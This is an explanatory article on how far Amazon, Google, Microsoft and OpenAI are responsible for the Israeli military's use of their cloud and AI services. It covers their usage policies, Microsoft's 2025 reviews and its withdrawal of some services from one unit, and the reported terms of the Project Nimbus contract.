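# Technology companies' responsibility for the Israeli military's use of commercial cloud and AI

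## The Mamram speech and the rules companies had in place, 2021 to early 2025

The Israeli military runs part of its computing on cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In a cloud service, the supplier owns the servers, and the customer pays by use for storage, processing power and ready-made software delivered over a network. The Gaza war that began in October 2023 led to a dispute over the suppliers' responsibility for how the military uses these services, which has since drawn in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. All four companies publish rules on what customers may do with their products. Rights groups, investors, employees, Israeli officials and the companies disagree about whether a supplier can enforce those rules on an army, how much of the army's use it can see, and what it should check before and during a contract.

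### The speech of 10 July 2024

Col. Racheli Dembinsky gave the first public confirmation from inside the army. She commanded Mamram, the Center of Computing and Information Systems, which runs data processing for the whole military. On 10 July 2024 she spoke to about 100 military and industry people at the "IT for IDF" conference in Rishon Lezion, near Tel Aviv. Yuval Abraham's *"Order from Amazon"* (2024) reported the speech on 4 August for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, which had obtained a recording. Responsible Statecraft's *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza* reprints the investigation.

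Dembinsky described an internal "operational cloud" on the army's own servers and called it a "weapons platform". It holds applications for marking bombing targets, a portal for live drone footage, and fire, command and control systems. When the ground invasion began in late October 2023, so many soldiers joined as users that the system overloaded. Mamram switched on every spare server in the army's warehouses and set up another data centre, but this was not enough, and the army decided to "go outside, to the civilian world". Her slides twice showed the logos of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure. She said the companies provided more capacity, but that the "most important" gain was their AI, and that working with them had brought "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. She did not name the services or explain what the army did with them. All Israel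 News' *IDF has fended off more than three billion cyberattacks since Oct 7* and Urgent Communications' *IDF has rebuffed 3 billion cyberattacks since Oct. 7, colonel claims* covered the same speech for its claim about cyberattacks, so the recording is not the only evidence that she gave it.

The more serious allegations come from sources Abraham did not name. Three intelligence sources described a server farm that AWS provides to Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate, which one said had "endless storage" for material from the mass surveillance of Gaza's population. The army needed the space mainly for billions of audio files. One source recalled working with two screens, one on the army's private systems and the other on AWS. Three sources who took part in attacks recalled cases in which AWS provided "supplementary information" before airstrikes on suspected militants, some of which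 killed many civilians. Defence sources called the material on AWS "negligible" in operational use compared with what the army keeps on its own machines, and the reported use in confirming strikes was rare. In one case an officer used AWS to find out who was inside a building full of refugees and sick people, and the army called off the attack.

The army replied that it had not moved classified information and attack systems from its internal cloud to the public ones. That seems compatible with much of the allegation, since the sources were mostly describing bulk recordings that the army's servers had no room for. Two named people give the allegation some support. Anatoly Kushnir, co-founder of Comm-IT, an Israeli firm that helps military units move to the cloud, told +972 that the most secret material and "the operational side" stay off it, "but there are intelligence things that are partially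 kept there". Yossi Sariel, then commander of the signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, had argued in a 2021 book that secret intelligence on this scale would fit "only in companies such as Amazon, Google, or Microsoft", though the book is evidence only of a plan. Only the unnamed sources link the cloud material to particular airstrikes.

### Where the software runs

How much a supplier can know about a workload (the programs and data a customer runs) depends a good deal on where the customer runs it. A military has roughly four options.

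The army can use its own servers, an arrangement called "on-premises". The supplier of a program may then see nothing of how it is used after delivery. These servers can still run commercial AI. Microsoft offers "disconnected containers", packages of AI software that work without an internet connection, and in 2022 Itai Binyamin, an AI expert then working with Azure, showed Mamram graduates how they could run Microsoft's AI on their own machines. In the demonstration, a face recognition tool picked out the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in a news video. This doesn't prove that the army later used the tool on anyone, but it does mean that the army could keep data on its own servers and still use commercial AI. Col. Assaf Navot, a former army technology official now at Comm-IT, described the aim as bringing the "brain" of the civilian clouds into the army's internal systems "without it living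 outside".

In a shared commercial cloud, or public cloud, thousands of customers use the same data centres, and software keeps their accounts apart. It is attractive in wartime because customers can add capacity quickly. One security source told +972 that pressing a button adds ten servers for another thousand dollars a month, or a thousand servers for a million dollars. Ordinarily, the supplier sees who holds the account, which services the customer uses and how much data it stores, but does not read the files.

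A supplier can also set aside part of its cloud for one customer, with separate access controls and sometimes separate machines or vetted staff. The supplier still owns the hardware and can switch it off, but fewer of its employees can see what is in that part.

A sovereign cloud runs inside a state's territory and under that state's legal and security conditions, often with limits on the supplier's own access. Israel has been moving towards this model. Kushnir said new data centres under Israeli jurisdiction had made it easier for "security entities, even the more sensitive ones" to store information without fear of overseas courts. Project Sirius, a planned system, would go further by giving the military and the Defense Ministry an exclusive air-gapped cloud, cut off from the internet and other networks, on infrastructure from the large cloud companies. As of August 2024, Israel had not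 signed a Sirius contract with any of them.

The data centres Kushnir had in mind belong to Project Nimbus, a contract reportedly worth $1.2 billion that Israel signed with Google and Amazon in 2021. Its stated goal was to move government ministries onto the two companies' public clouds. Google opened its Israeli data centres in 2022 and Amazon in 2023. The Intercept, in a report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces, identified both the Defense Ministry and the military as Nimbus customers. It also found, in a 63-page government procurement document, that two state-owned arms makers must buy cloud computing from Google and Amazon. According to +972's sources, since October 2023 the companies had been serving army units that deal with classified information, mostly through Nimbus, although earlier press reports had said the military would upload only unclassified material.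 +972 could not establish whether the army bought the AWS intelligence store through Nimbus. Microsoft had long been the military's main cloud supplier but lost the Nimbus tender, and part of the Defense Ministry's work then began to move to its rivals. Leaked finance ministry documents, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre also summarises, point to unusual controls on the two suppliers.

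### Principles and contract terms

The companies' rules consist of AI principles and acceptable-use policies. AI principles are public statements of what a company will and won't build or sell. Customers don't sign them, and the company can rewrite them at any time. An acceptable-use policy is part of the contract, so the supplier can cut off service to a customer who breaches it. However, the enforcement clauses quoted below allow the supplier to act without requiring it to, and a person under surveillance generally can't invoke the policy because they aren't a party to the contract. A government with enough buying power may also negotiate its own terms, so the published policy may differ from what a given ministry signed.

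Microsoft applies the same acceptable-use policy to military and civilian customers. The February 2025 version forbids use of Microsoft's online services "in a way prohibited by law, regulation, governmental order or decree" or "to violate the rights of others". It does not mention armies, weapons or surveillance. An intelligence unit acting under valid domestic orders could plausibly satisfy the first phrase, so any restriction on it would depend mostly on the second, but the policy does not define whose rights count or under which law. Another clause makes the customer bear the risk of uses in which a failure of the service could kill or injure someone, but it does not cover harm from a service that works as the customer intends. After a breach, Microsoft may suspend the service, normally with notice and "only to the extent reasonably necessary". The version online in October 2026 keeps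 all these terms and adds others, mostly to protect Microsoft's own products, for example from scraping and theft of AI models.

Microsoft applied a second, much stricter set of rules to AI. In early 2025 the contract bound customers of its generative AI to the *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, which required "meaningful human oversight" where appropriate. Microsoft merged its separate AI codes into one that February and revised the result on 1 April 2025. The April text bans use "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society", which, read literally, would rule out almost any use in combat. It also bans "unlawful tracking, surveillance, stalking, or harassment" and, separately, ongoing surveillance of a person "without the individual's valid consent". A nearby clause on inferring sensitive information lets state bodies under judicial oversight do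 so lawfully, but the clause on ongoing surveillance has no such exception.

The code covers AI services but not plain storage, which is a large gap. An archive of intercepted calls on Azure would fall only under the general policy. If the customer ran Microsoft's speech-to-text software on the calls, the code would also apply. Customers who break the code may lose access "at Microsoft's sole discretion", and Microsoft did withdraw some services from the Israel Ministry of Defense (IMOD) in 2025. The October 2026 terms also let Microsoft use automated classifiers to look for violations in AI services.

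Amazon last updated its acceptable-use policy on 1 July 2021, the year of the Nimbus contract, and the same text was still online in August 2026. AWS (2021) forbids "any illegal or fraudulent activity", use "to violate the rights of others" and use "to threaten, incite, promote, or actively encourage violence, terrorism, or other serious harm". The last ban seems to be aimed at propaganda and does not plainly cover an army that carries out violence without promoting it. Amazon "may investigate" and may disable access. Its rules for AI go further. In the version of 13 January 2025, AWS (2025) bars "unlawful tracking, monitoring, and identification" and use of its AI "to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorization or control", which implies that a lethal function is allowed with a human in control. Unlike Amazon's general terms, the AI policy also requires customers to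 tell Amazon, on request, what they intend to do with its AI. Whether Amazon has ever asked the Israeli military is not public.

Google's best-known rule was never a contract term. In its AI Principles of 2018, Google listed four kinds of AI it would not "design or deploy":

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury"
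- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose goes against international law and human rights

In the same document, Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue, so the pledge did not ban military customers. The pledge also concerned Google's own conduct, so if an army rents a general-purpose image or speech tool and uses it for targeting, it is arguable whether Google has "deployed" anything for that purpose. The 2018 text partly anticipated this by including, among the factors Google would weigh, whether it was providing general-purpose tools or custom work. Gabriel Schubiner, a former Google employee who organises with the protest group No Tech For Apartheid, told +972 that such principles have "no real effect", because the companies cannot know in real time how customers use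 their services.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it "will not pursue". Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) compared the page with earlier screenshots and found the whole passage gone. Google's *Responsible AI* post of the same day cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. Google promised to "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) treated the change as a retreat, which is hard to dispute on weapons and surveillance. But the 2018 text already weighed benefits against risks, and the reference to international law remained, but as an aim instead of a prohibition. ConductAtlas,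 an automated tracker of company policies, found the commitment to "align with" those principles of law still on Google's page in September 2026. Google's post mentions its enforceable rules only in passing, as separate product policies and terms of use with "prohibitions like illegal use of our services".

Of the four companies' rules, only OpenAI's named the military outright. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policies listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among the banned activities with a high risk of physical harm. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that a general rewrite had removed the second phrase but kept a ban on using the service to "develop or use weapons". OpenAI first said the rewrite was meant to make the policies more readable. In a later email, its spokesperson, Niko Felix, added that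 the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon research agency DARPA. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, pointed out to The Intercept that the narrower wording does not rule out support for the systems around a weapon, as long as nobody is developing the weapon itself. The work for which Dembinsky praised the cloud companies six months later largely fits that description.

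OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, ban "weapons development, procurement, or use" and any use for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". OpenAI can grant exceptions to approved partners. Its principles for these approvals do not rule out targeting, but OpenAI asks for "heightened scrutiny" of systems that automate much of the targeting process. It refuses to support war crimes or the use of force without appropriate human judgment. It also refuses to support mass surveillance, but only when a government is surveilling its own population "or other people within its jurisdiction". OpenAI does not define "jurisdiction", so it is unclear whether this covers Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

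Principles like these have more force when a contract repeats them. For example, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes language against domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons" that the company and the Pentagon added to their agreement. The seller also matters, because a customer who buys OpenAI's models through Azure deals with Microsoft, whose code of conduct covers those models.

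### Three relations to harm

From January 2024, none of the four companies had a published rule that barred military customers as such, and the rules they did have depended on words like "unlawful" and "rights", which a supplier interprets for itself. Critics therefore tend to argue from an outside standard, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are not binding law, but many companies, including these suppliers, have publicly committed to them. Under the principles, every company should carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for any harm to people that is linked to its business. How the company should then respond depends on its connection to the harm.

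A company may *cause* harm by its own acts. Suppose a cloud company locks the fire exits of its data centre and workers die in a fire. It has to stop or prevent such harm and provide a remedy.

A company may *contribute* to harm that someone else commits. A software firm would do so if a police force asked it for a tool that picks out members of one ethnic group for arrest and it built one. The firm would have to stop contributing, use its leverage (its power to change the conduct of the party causing the harm) to reduce any remaining harm, and help provide a remedy.

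A harm may also be *directly linked* to a company's products through a business relationship, even if the company did not contribute to it. Suppose a ministry buys ordinary spreadsheet software and one office, without the seller's knowledge, uses it to keep a list of journalists to jail. The seller should use its leverage to try to prevent or reduce the harm, and try to gain more leverage if it has too little. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, weighing how severe the abuse is and whether leaving would hurt people. The principles do not require it to pay for a remedy.

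Most of the argument about cloud services is over whether a company is contributing to abuse or is only directly linked to it. A company can move from the second category to the first without changing its product. In a 2017 letter about banks, the UN human rights office advised that a lender that learns of abuse by a client, and over time fails to take reasonable steps, could come to be contributing to it. If the same reasoning holds for a cloud supplier, its responsibility depends largely on what it knew, when it knew it, and whether it had set up its contracts and systems so that it could find out.

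## Microsoft's reviews and its withdrawal of services, January 2025 to June 2026

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft switched off some of the cloud and AI services that a unit of the Israeli military was using. The case is the best available test of whether an acceptable-use policy can constrain an army, because Microsoft investigated the same customer twice in one year, reached different conclusions, and explained part of its method each time.

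### The leaks of January and February 2025

*Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, a January 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine with Local Call and the Guardian, drew on commercial records from the Defense Ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. Dozens of army units had bought Azure services. They included Unit 8200, the military prosecutors, and the air force's Ofek unit, which manages databases of potential targets for airstrikes. In the first year of the war, translation made up about half of the ministry's average monthly use of Microsoft's AI, and OpenAI's GPT-4 made up about a quarter. Between October 2023 and June 2024, the ministry paid $10 million for 19,000 hours of support from Microsoft's engineers.

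A month later, in the Associated Press (AP) investigation *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the attack of 7 October 2023. +972 put the figure for the same month at 64 times. Both could be right, because they used different baselines. +972 compared March with the whole month before the war, while AP compared it with a period around the week before the attack, though its wording leaves the exact period unclear. Neither published the amounts of use behind its figure. The army began buying GPT-4 only in August 2023, so both increases were probably from a low base.

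AP found that the data the military stored on Microsoft's servers grew much less, doubling to more than 13.6 petabytes (13.6 million gigabytes) by July 2024. The military's use of Microsoft's computing power rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war.

These figures show that the army relied heavily on Microsoft, but the leaked records did not specify how units used its services. About a third of the purchases were for air-gapped systems, which makes combat or intelligence work more likely than administrative work such as payroll. An Israeli intelligence officer told AP that the army used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate calls and messages from mass surveillance, which it could check against its own targeting systems. Another officer had seen targeting mistakes based on bad machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, though AP did not say whose software had produced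 the translations. The military replied that analysts and senior officers examine targets independently, and that AI tools produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy". Microsoft declined to comment.

### Whose rules covered OpenAI's models

The army bought GPT-4 through Azure and had no contract with OpenAI. The purchases began in August 2023, five months before OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses. OpenAI told +972 Magazine and AP that it had no partnership with the Israeli military, which is consistent with the leaked records. It did not answer +972's questions about what it knew of the army's use of its products. It also told AP that its policies prohibit customers from using its products to develop weapons, destroy property or harm people.

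Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relays a Wired report that the US Defense Department tried OpenAI's models through Azure in 2023. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to Wired that the Azure version was subject to Microsoft's terms of service. If the same holds for Israel, the IMOD was bound only by Microsoft's rules and not by OpenAI's ban.

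Microsoft had a chance to ask questions before it sold the models, because its rules for the service, as they stood in late 2024, required customers to register and gave access only to those it approved. It is not publicly known what, if anything, the ministry declared about its plans.

### The May 2025 review

By spring 2025 Microsoft also faced pressure from No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees campaigning for the company to end its contracts with the Israeli military. In a statement of 15 May, Microsoft (2025) cited concerns among employees and the public as the reason for a review. AP, in a report carried by Fortune, said the statement appeared to be Microsoft's first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war. A few days later, an engineer interrupted chief executive Satya Nadella's speech at the company's developer conference to ask how Azure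 was powering "Israeli war crimes".

Microsoft had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm, which it did not name, for additional fact-finding. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found "no evidence to date" that Azure or Microsoft's AI had been used to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms of service or AI code of conduct.

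Microsoft said it could see neither how customers use its software on their own servers nor the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. "By definition, our reviews do not cover these situations," it wrote. This is a large exclusion that may well include air-gapped systems, for which the army had made about a third of its purchases. Microsoft also does not open a customer's files in an investigation of this kind, a limit it did not mention until September.

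Given those limits, the finding on harm means little. If an officer used a translated phone call to choose a target, the evidence would be in the army's systems, and a Microsoft account manager would not know about it. The finding on compliance was easier to test and held for four months.

Microsoft disclosed in the same statement that, in the weeks after 7 October, it had given the Israeli government "limited emergency support" beyond its commercial contracts to help rescue hostages. It approved some requests and refused others, which suggests that it can vet a military customer's uses one at a time.

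### The store of phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call into a much more specific allegation. +972's account, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, is based on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian.

In late 2021, Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, met Nadella at Microsoft's headquarters and won his support for a customised, segregated area within Azure. Until then, the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinian "suspects" on its own servers. With Azure, it began to store the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

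By July 2025, according to the leaked documents, Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. +972 equated the data in the Netherlands with 200 million hours of audio, which is better read as an illustration of size than as a count of recordings. It implies about 58 megabytes an hour, twice what uncompressed telephone audio needs. The documents also do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

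Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the store to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, and that it often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. An officer who had recently served there said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, the store was "where they find the excuse". Several sources insisted that it had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. The documents support the allegation about storage, but the evidence for these uses is testimony from sources the reporters did not name.

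How much Microsoft knew is less clear. The company said that Nadella attended the 2021 meeting for only 10 minutes, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that it had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians or the collection of their calls. The Guardian reported, however, that Unit 8200 had told Microsoft it meant to move up to 70 per cent of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. Microsoft's staff estimated in 2023 that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. The documents do not seem to state what the data was for. One intelligence source said that executives at the Israeli subsidiary were "not supposed to be told exactly what it is", but heard that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio. Documents therefore support the claim that Microsoft knew it would host intelligence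 data on a large scale, but only an unnamed source supports the claim that some of its staff could guess the contents.

The Israeli military first replied that it worked with civilian companies under "regulated and legally supervised agreements" and in accordance with international law. After publication, it sent a second statement denying that Microsoft was working or had worked with it "on the storage or processing of data". This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it supplied the ministry with Azure cloud services.

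In an internal opinion in 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on corporate supply chains could lead to orders "to prevent or restrict services" to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Microsoft later withdrew services without a court order.

### How the Covington review reached a finding

On 15 August Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm, because the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations". Microsoft also said that its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. The only policy that covers plain storage is the general acceptable-use policy, which does not mention surveillance, so Microsoft was presumably reading the ban into its clause on "the rights of others". Because Microsoft decides what its terms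 mean, vague terms gave it more power over this customer than a narrow list of banned uses might have.

Protesters entered the office of Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, in late August. On 25 September Smith wrote to employees that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" some of the services it supplied to one unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. The public version of the message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, said investigators had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

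The investigators worked from Microsoft's own business records (financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages), and nobody had opened the ministry's files. Microsoft's billing data would normally show how much each subscription stored, in which data centre, and which AI tools it used. If one subscription holds thousands of terabytes and also buys a lot of transcription and translation, the customer is probably processing recorded speech. Correspondence between engineers and the customer may then show what the system was for.

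An investigator can't tell from such records whose voices are on the recordings, under what authority an army intercepted them, or whether an analyst later used a recording to choose a target. Judged by volume alone, the files could be drone video or backups. The evidence that the data was Palestinians' phone calls therefore came mostly from the journalists' sources, unless Microsoft's emails were more explicit than it has disclosed. Smith partly acknowledged this reliance when he thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

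The investigators in May had also read company documents and interviewed dozens of staff, so lack of access to customer content can't explain why they missed this. They most likely found it in August because they then knew which unit, country and kind of data to look for. Employees in Israel may also have withheld information, a possibility Microsoft later investigated.

Smith never wrote outright that the unit had broken the terms, only that Microsoft was taking steps "to ensure compliance" with them. The company was apparently more direct in private. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services* cites a Guardian report that Microsoft told Israeli officials Unit 8200 had "violated the company's terms of service". Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been legitimate. Having found a suspicious pattern, the company could therefore ask the customer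 to explain it and did not have to establish what was in the files. Microsoft has not said what the ministry answered.

### What the withdrawal changed

The cut-off was narrow. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an AP report, noted that the military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft would not tell AP whether the unit was Unit 8200, or how it would keep the army from moving the surveillance to another subscription. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of No Azure for Apartheid, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but objected that Microsoft had disabled only "a small subset of services to only one unit" and left most of the contract intact. Nasr was one of more than a dozen Microsoft employees who had lost their jobs or been arrested over protests. Smith said that cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

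The data had probably been moved by then. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, which summarises the Guardian, reports that up to 8,000 terabytes were hastily moved out of the Dutch data centre after the August article. Sources said the data might be going to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to requests for comment, so the destination remains unconfirmed.

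An Israeli security official told AP, on condition of anonymity, that Microsoft's move had caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The claim is credible, even though the official had reason to play down a loss. The cut-off came 50 days after the Guardian's article, and *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli press reports that the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data. If the official was right, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance but did not stop it.

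Yotam Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford and a former clerk at Israel's Supreme Court, nevertheless sees power in what Microsoft did. He argues that courts tend to defer to governments on national security and that an intelligence service under pressure after 7 October can't be relied on to restrain itself. A company that owns the infrastructure may then be one of the few outside checks on surveillance. But he doubts that companies are well placed to judge which surveillance is justified, and he asks where they would stop. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance itself and not just to hosting it, should it also worry about the unit's use of Word, Excel and Windows? He warns that if cut-offs become common, security agencies may avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones.

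Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that Israeli defence computing units had, by industry estimates, moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as desktop software. Both are also American companies, but they had signed special agreements with the Israeli state. A supplier has little leverage if its customer can move to a competitor with more accommodating terms.

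### Microsoft Israel and the final summary

The same Globes article described a separate inquiry into Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. A team from headquarters had gone to Israel to examine the sales department that dealt with the Defense Ministry, because of a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left after four years in the post, as did several managers in its governance department, and Microsoft France took temporary charge of the office. Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* also tied his departure to the review, but ArcaMax noted that neither Haimovich nor Microsoft gave a reason beyond a "new professional path". No Azure for Apartheid told The National (2026) that the company was trying to hide its actions.

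If the claim about the managers is true, part of what Microsoft "could not see" was visible to some of its own employees. Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* reported, citing people familiar with the inquiry, that the inquiry examined "conflicting loyalties" among staff in Tel Aviv after the October attack. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists there. Security clearances may add to the problem, because an employee with one may learn what a system does but be forbidden to tell a manager abroad.

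In early June 2026 Microsoft closed the affair with Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. After suggestions from the firm, Microsoft announced five measures:

- stronger human rights checks before it signs contracts related to national security
- a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States
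- periodic reviews of its acceptable-use and national security policies when a project or the political situation changes, with clearer triggers for extra due diligence in conflict zones
- more guidance for employees on what the policies mean in practice and when to escalate a question
- additional ways to report concerns, including a channel called "Trusted Technology Review", which accepts anonymous reports and which Smith had announced the previous autumn

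The five measures are mostly meant to get information to the right people inside Microsoft, a sensible place to start given the evidence above. The clearance review addresses the suspected failure in Israel, and a contract check comes when a supplier has the most leverage. But none of the five gives Microsoft a new way to see what a customer does after signing. Ynetnews described the periodic reviews as a way to ensure that customers comply, whereas Microsoft committed only to reviewing its policies "and their application". It also set no threshold for suspending a service and established no right to audit a military customer.

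The summary also gives few facts. In August 2025 Microsoft had promised to publish the review's factual findings, but those on the stored phone calls take up a few sentences and add almost nothing to Smith's message of September 2025. Microsoft did not publish Covington's report or say which services it had disabled, how much data they held, or what had happened to the data. On the last point, it said only that, according to press reports, the ministry "apparently planned" to move the data to a competitor. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) pointed out that the summary also omits the departures from Microsoft Israel.

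Microsoft still supplies the IMOD with software, professional services, Azure and AI, including translation. The ministry is due to renew its contract at the end of 2026, and according to Globes both sides want to continue on a smaller scale. In August, Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) reported that Nati Amsterdam, a former head of Nvidia in Israel, had been appointed to run Microsoft Israel. Amsterdam will be responsible for the negotiations, which would also be an early test of the stricter contract checks.

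## Google, Amazon and the Nimbus contract, October 2025 to November 2026

Google and Amazon had apparently signed away the power to cut off service, which Microsoft had used against Unit 8200. On 29 October 2025, a month after Microsoft's cut-off, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported the terms of Project Nimbus from leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. The Wire carries +972's full text. The contract is still secret, so this account relies on the documents the reporters saw and on people who knew the negotiations.

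### A ban on cutting Israel off

Under the reported terms, Google and Amazon may not suspend or restrict the Israeli government's access to their clouds, even if it breaks their terms of service or they change their policies. This rule covers military units and security services as well as civilian ministries. A company that broke it would face financial penalties and a lawsuit. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, add that the deal treats a withdrawal like Microsoft's as a way to "discriminate" against the Israeli government.

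According to a Finance Ministry analysis, the state may use any service in any way that Israeli law permits, as long as it does not infringe copyright or resell the technology. It may also store "any content data they wish". In effect, Israeli law replaces the supplier's acceptable-use policy, so the supplier probably cannot enforce that policy against an intelligence unit acting on orders that are valid in Israel.

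Israeli officials wanted these terms two years before the Gaza war. They feared that employees or shareholders would press the companies to drop Israel as a customer over abuses in the occupied territories, or that rights groups would sue in European countries whose laws hold companies responsible for their supply chains. One document described a concern that a supplier might decide "a certain customer is causing them damage" and stop selling to it. The officials thought a legal challenge abroad was unlikely at the time, so the clause was a precaution. Microsoft's withdrawal in 2025, after press reports and employee protests, came close to what they had feared.

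Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept the terms. If so, a supplier that wanted to keep control over how its services were used was at a disadvantage in the bidding.

### The coded payment

The second unusual term concerns foreign courts. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel US cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad, and a court may forbid the company to tell the customer. The contract reportedly gets around such a gag order as follows:

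1. A foreign authority orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and to keep the order secret.
2. The company hands over the data.
3. Within 24 hours it pays the Israeli government a sum in shekels that begins with the country's telephone dialling code, with zeros added to make four digits. For the United States (+1) it pays 1,000 shekels, and for Italy (+39) it pays 3,900.
4. If the company concludes that the gag order rules out even this signal, it pays 100,000 shekels (about $30,000) instead.

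The contract calls the payment "special compensation", but it became known as the "wink". The payment would let Israel learn of the order and protest or prepare for a case, but it would not keep the data from the foreign authority. The fourth step, a payment of 100,000 shekels, is odd as a legal precaution because it hides the country but still reveals that a secret order exists, which a gag order usually forbids.

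Former US prosecutors told the Guardian that the signals could violate the companies' duty to keep a subpoena secret. Other experts called the mechanism a "clever" workaround that might satisfy the letter of the law but not its spirit. Israeli officials also noted that their demands "might collide" with US law and that the companies might have to break either the contract or the law.

Both companies deny evading legal orders. Amazon said it had no "processes in place to circumvent our confidentiality obligations". Google called the idea that it would evade its obligations "categorically wrong", but declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. The Finance Ministry called it "baseless" to suggest that Israel compels companies to break the law, but confirmed that both are "bound by stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests". These replies deny illegal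 conduct but do not deny that the clause exists. Neither company would say whether it had sent a wink, and there is no public evidence that either has.

### Google's account of what Nimbus is for

Google's standard statement is that Nimbus is "not directed at" classified or highly sensitive work, or at military work that bears on weapons or intelligence. It repeated this when asked about the tender document that names two state-owned arms makers, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), as Nimbus customers. If these firms need cloud services, they must buy them from the two Nimbus suppliers, according to The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024). A customer named in the document that wants another supplier must ask two government committees for an exemption.

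The tender does not specify what the arms makers would run on Nimbus, which could be administrative work such as payroll. Rafael announced in June 2023 that it was moving some "unclassified" work to Amazon. The Intercept's *As Israel Bombed Gaza, Amazon Did Business With Its Bomb-Makers*, based on internal Amazon financial data and emails, reports that Amazon sold services to both firms in 2024 and 2025. Rafael makes guidance kits for bombs and the Spike missile, both of which Israel has used in Gaza. In 2024 Rafael sought to test generative AI models through Amazon, including Anthropic's Claude, and was able to buy access. Anthropic's rules forbid customers to use its models to design or produce weapons. The files do not show what Rafael did with Claude, and Anthropic told The Intercept only that all users must follow its policy.

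Google's statement may still be accurate in a narrow sense. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes internal Google papers in which Nimbus covers unclassified work for the Defense Ministry and for Shin Bet, the domestic security service. A separate contract, code-named "Natrolite", was to cover classified work, and Google did not answer questions about its role in it. But Israel decides what is unclassified, and an unclassified file of names and photographs could still help soldiers decide whom to detain. The phrase "not directed at" also refers to the contract's intended use, while the reported terms let the customer decide what to put on the cloud.

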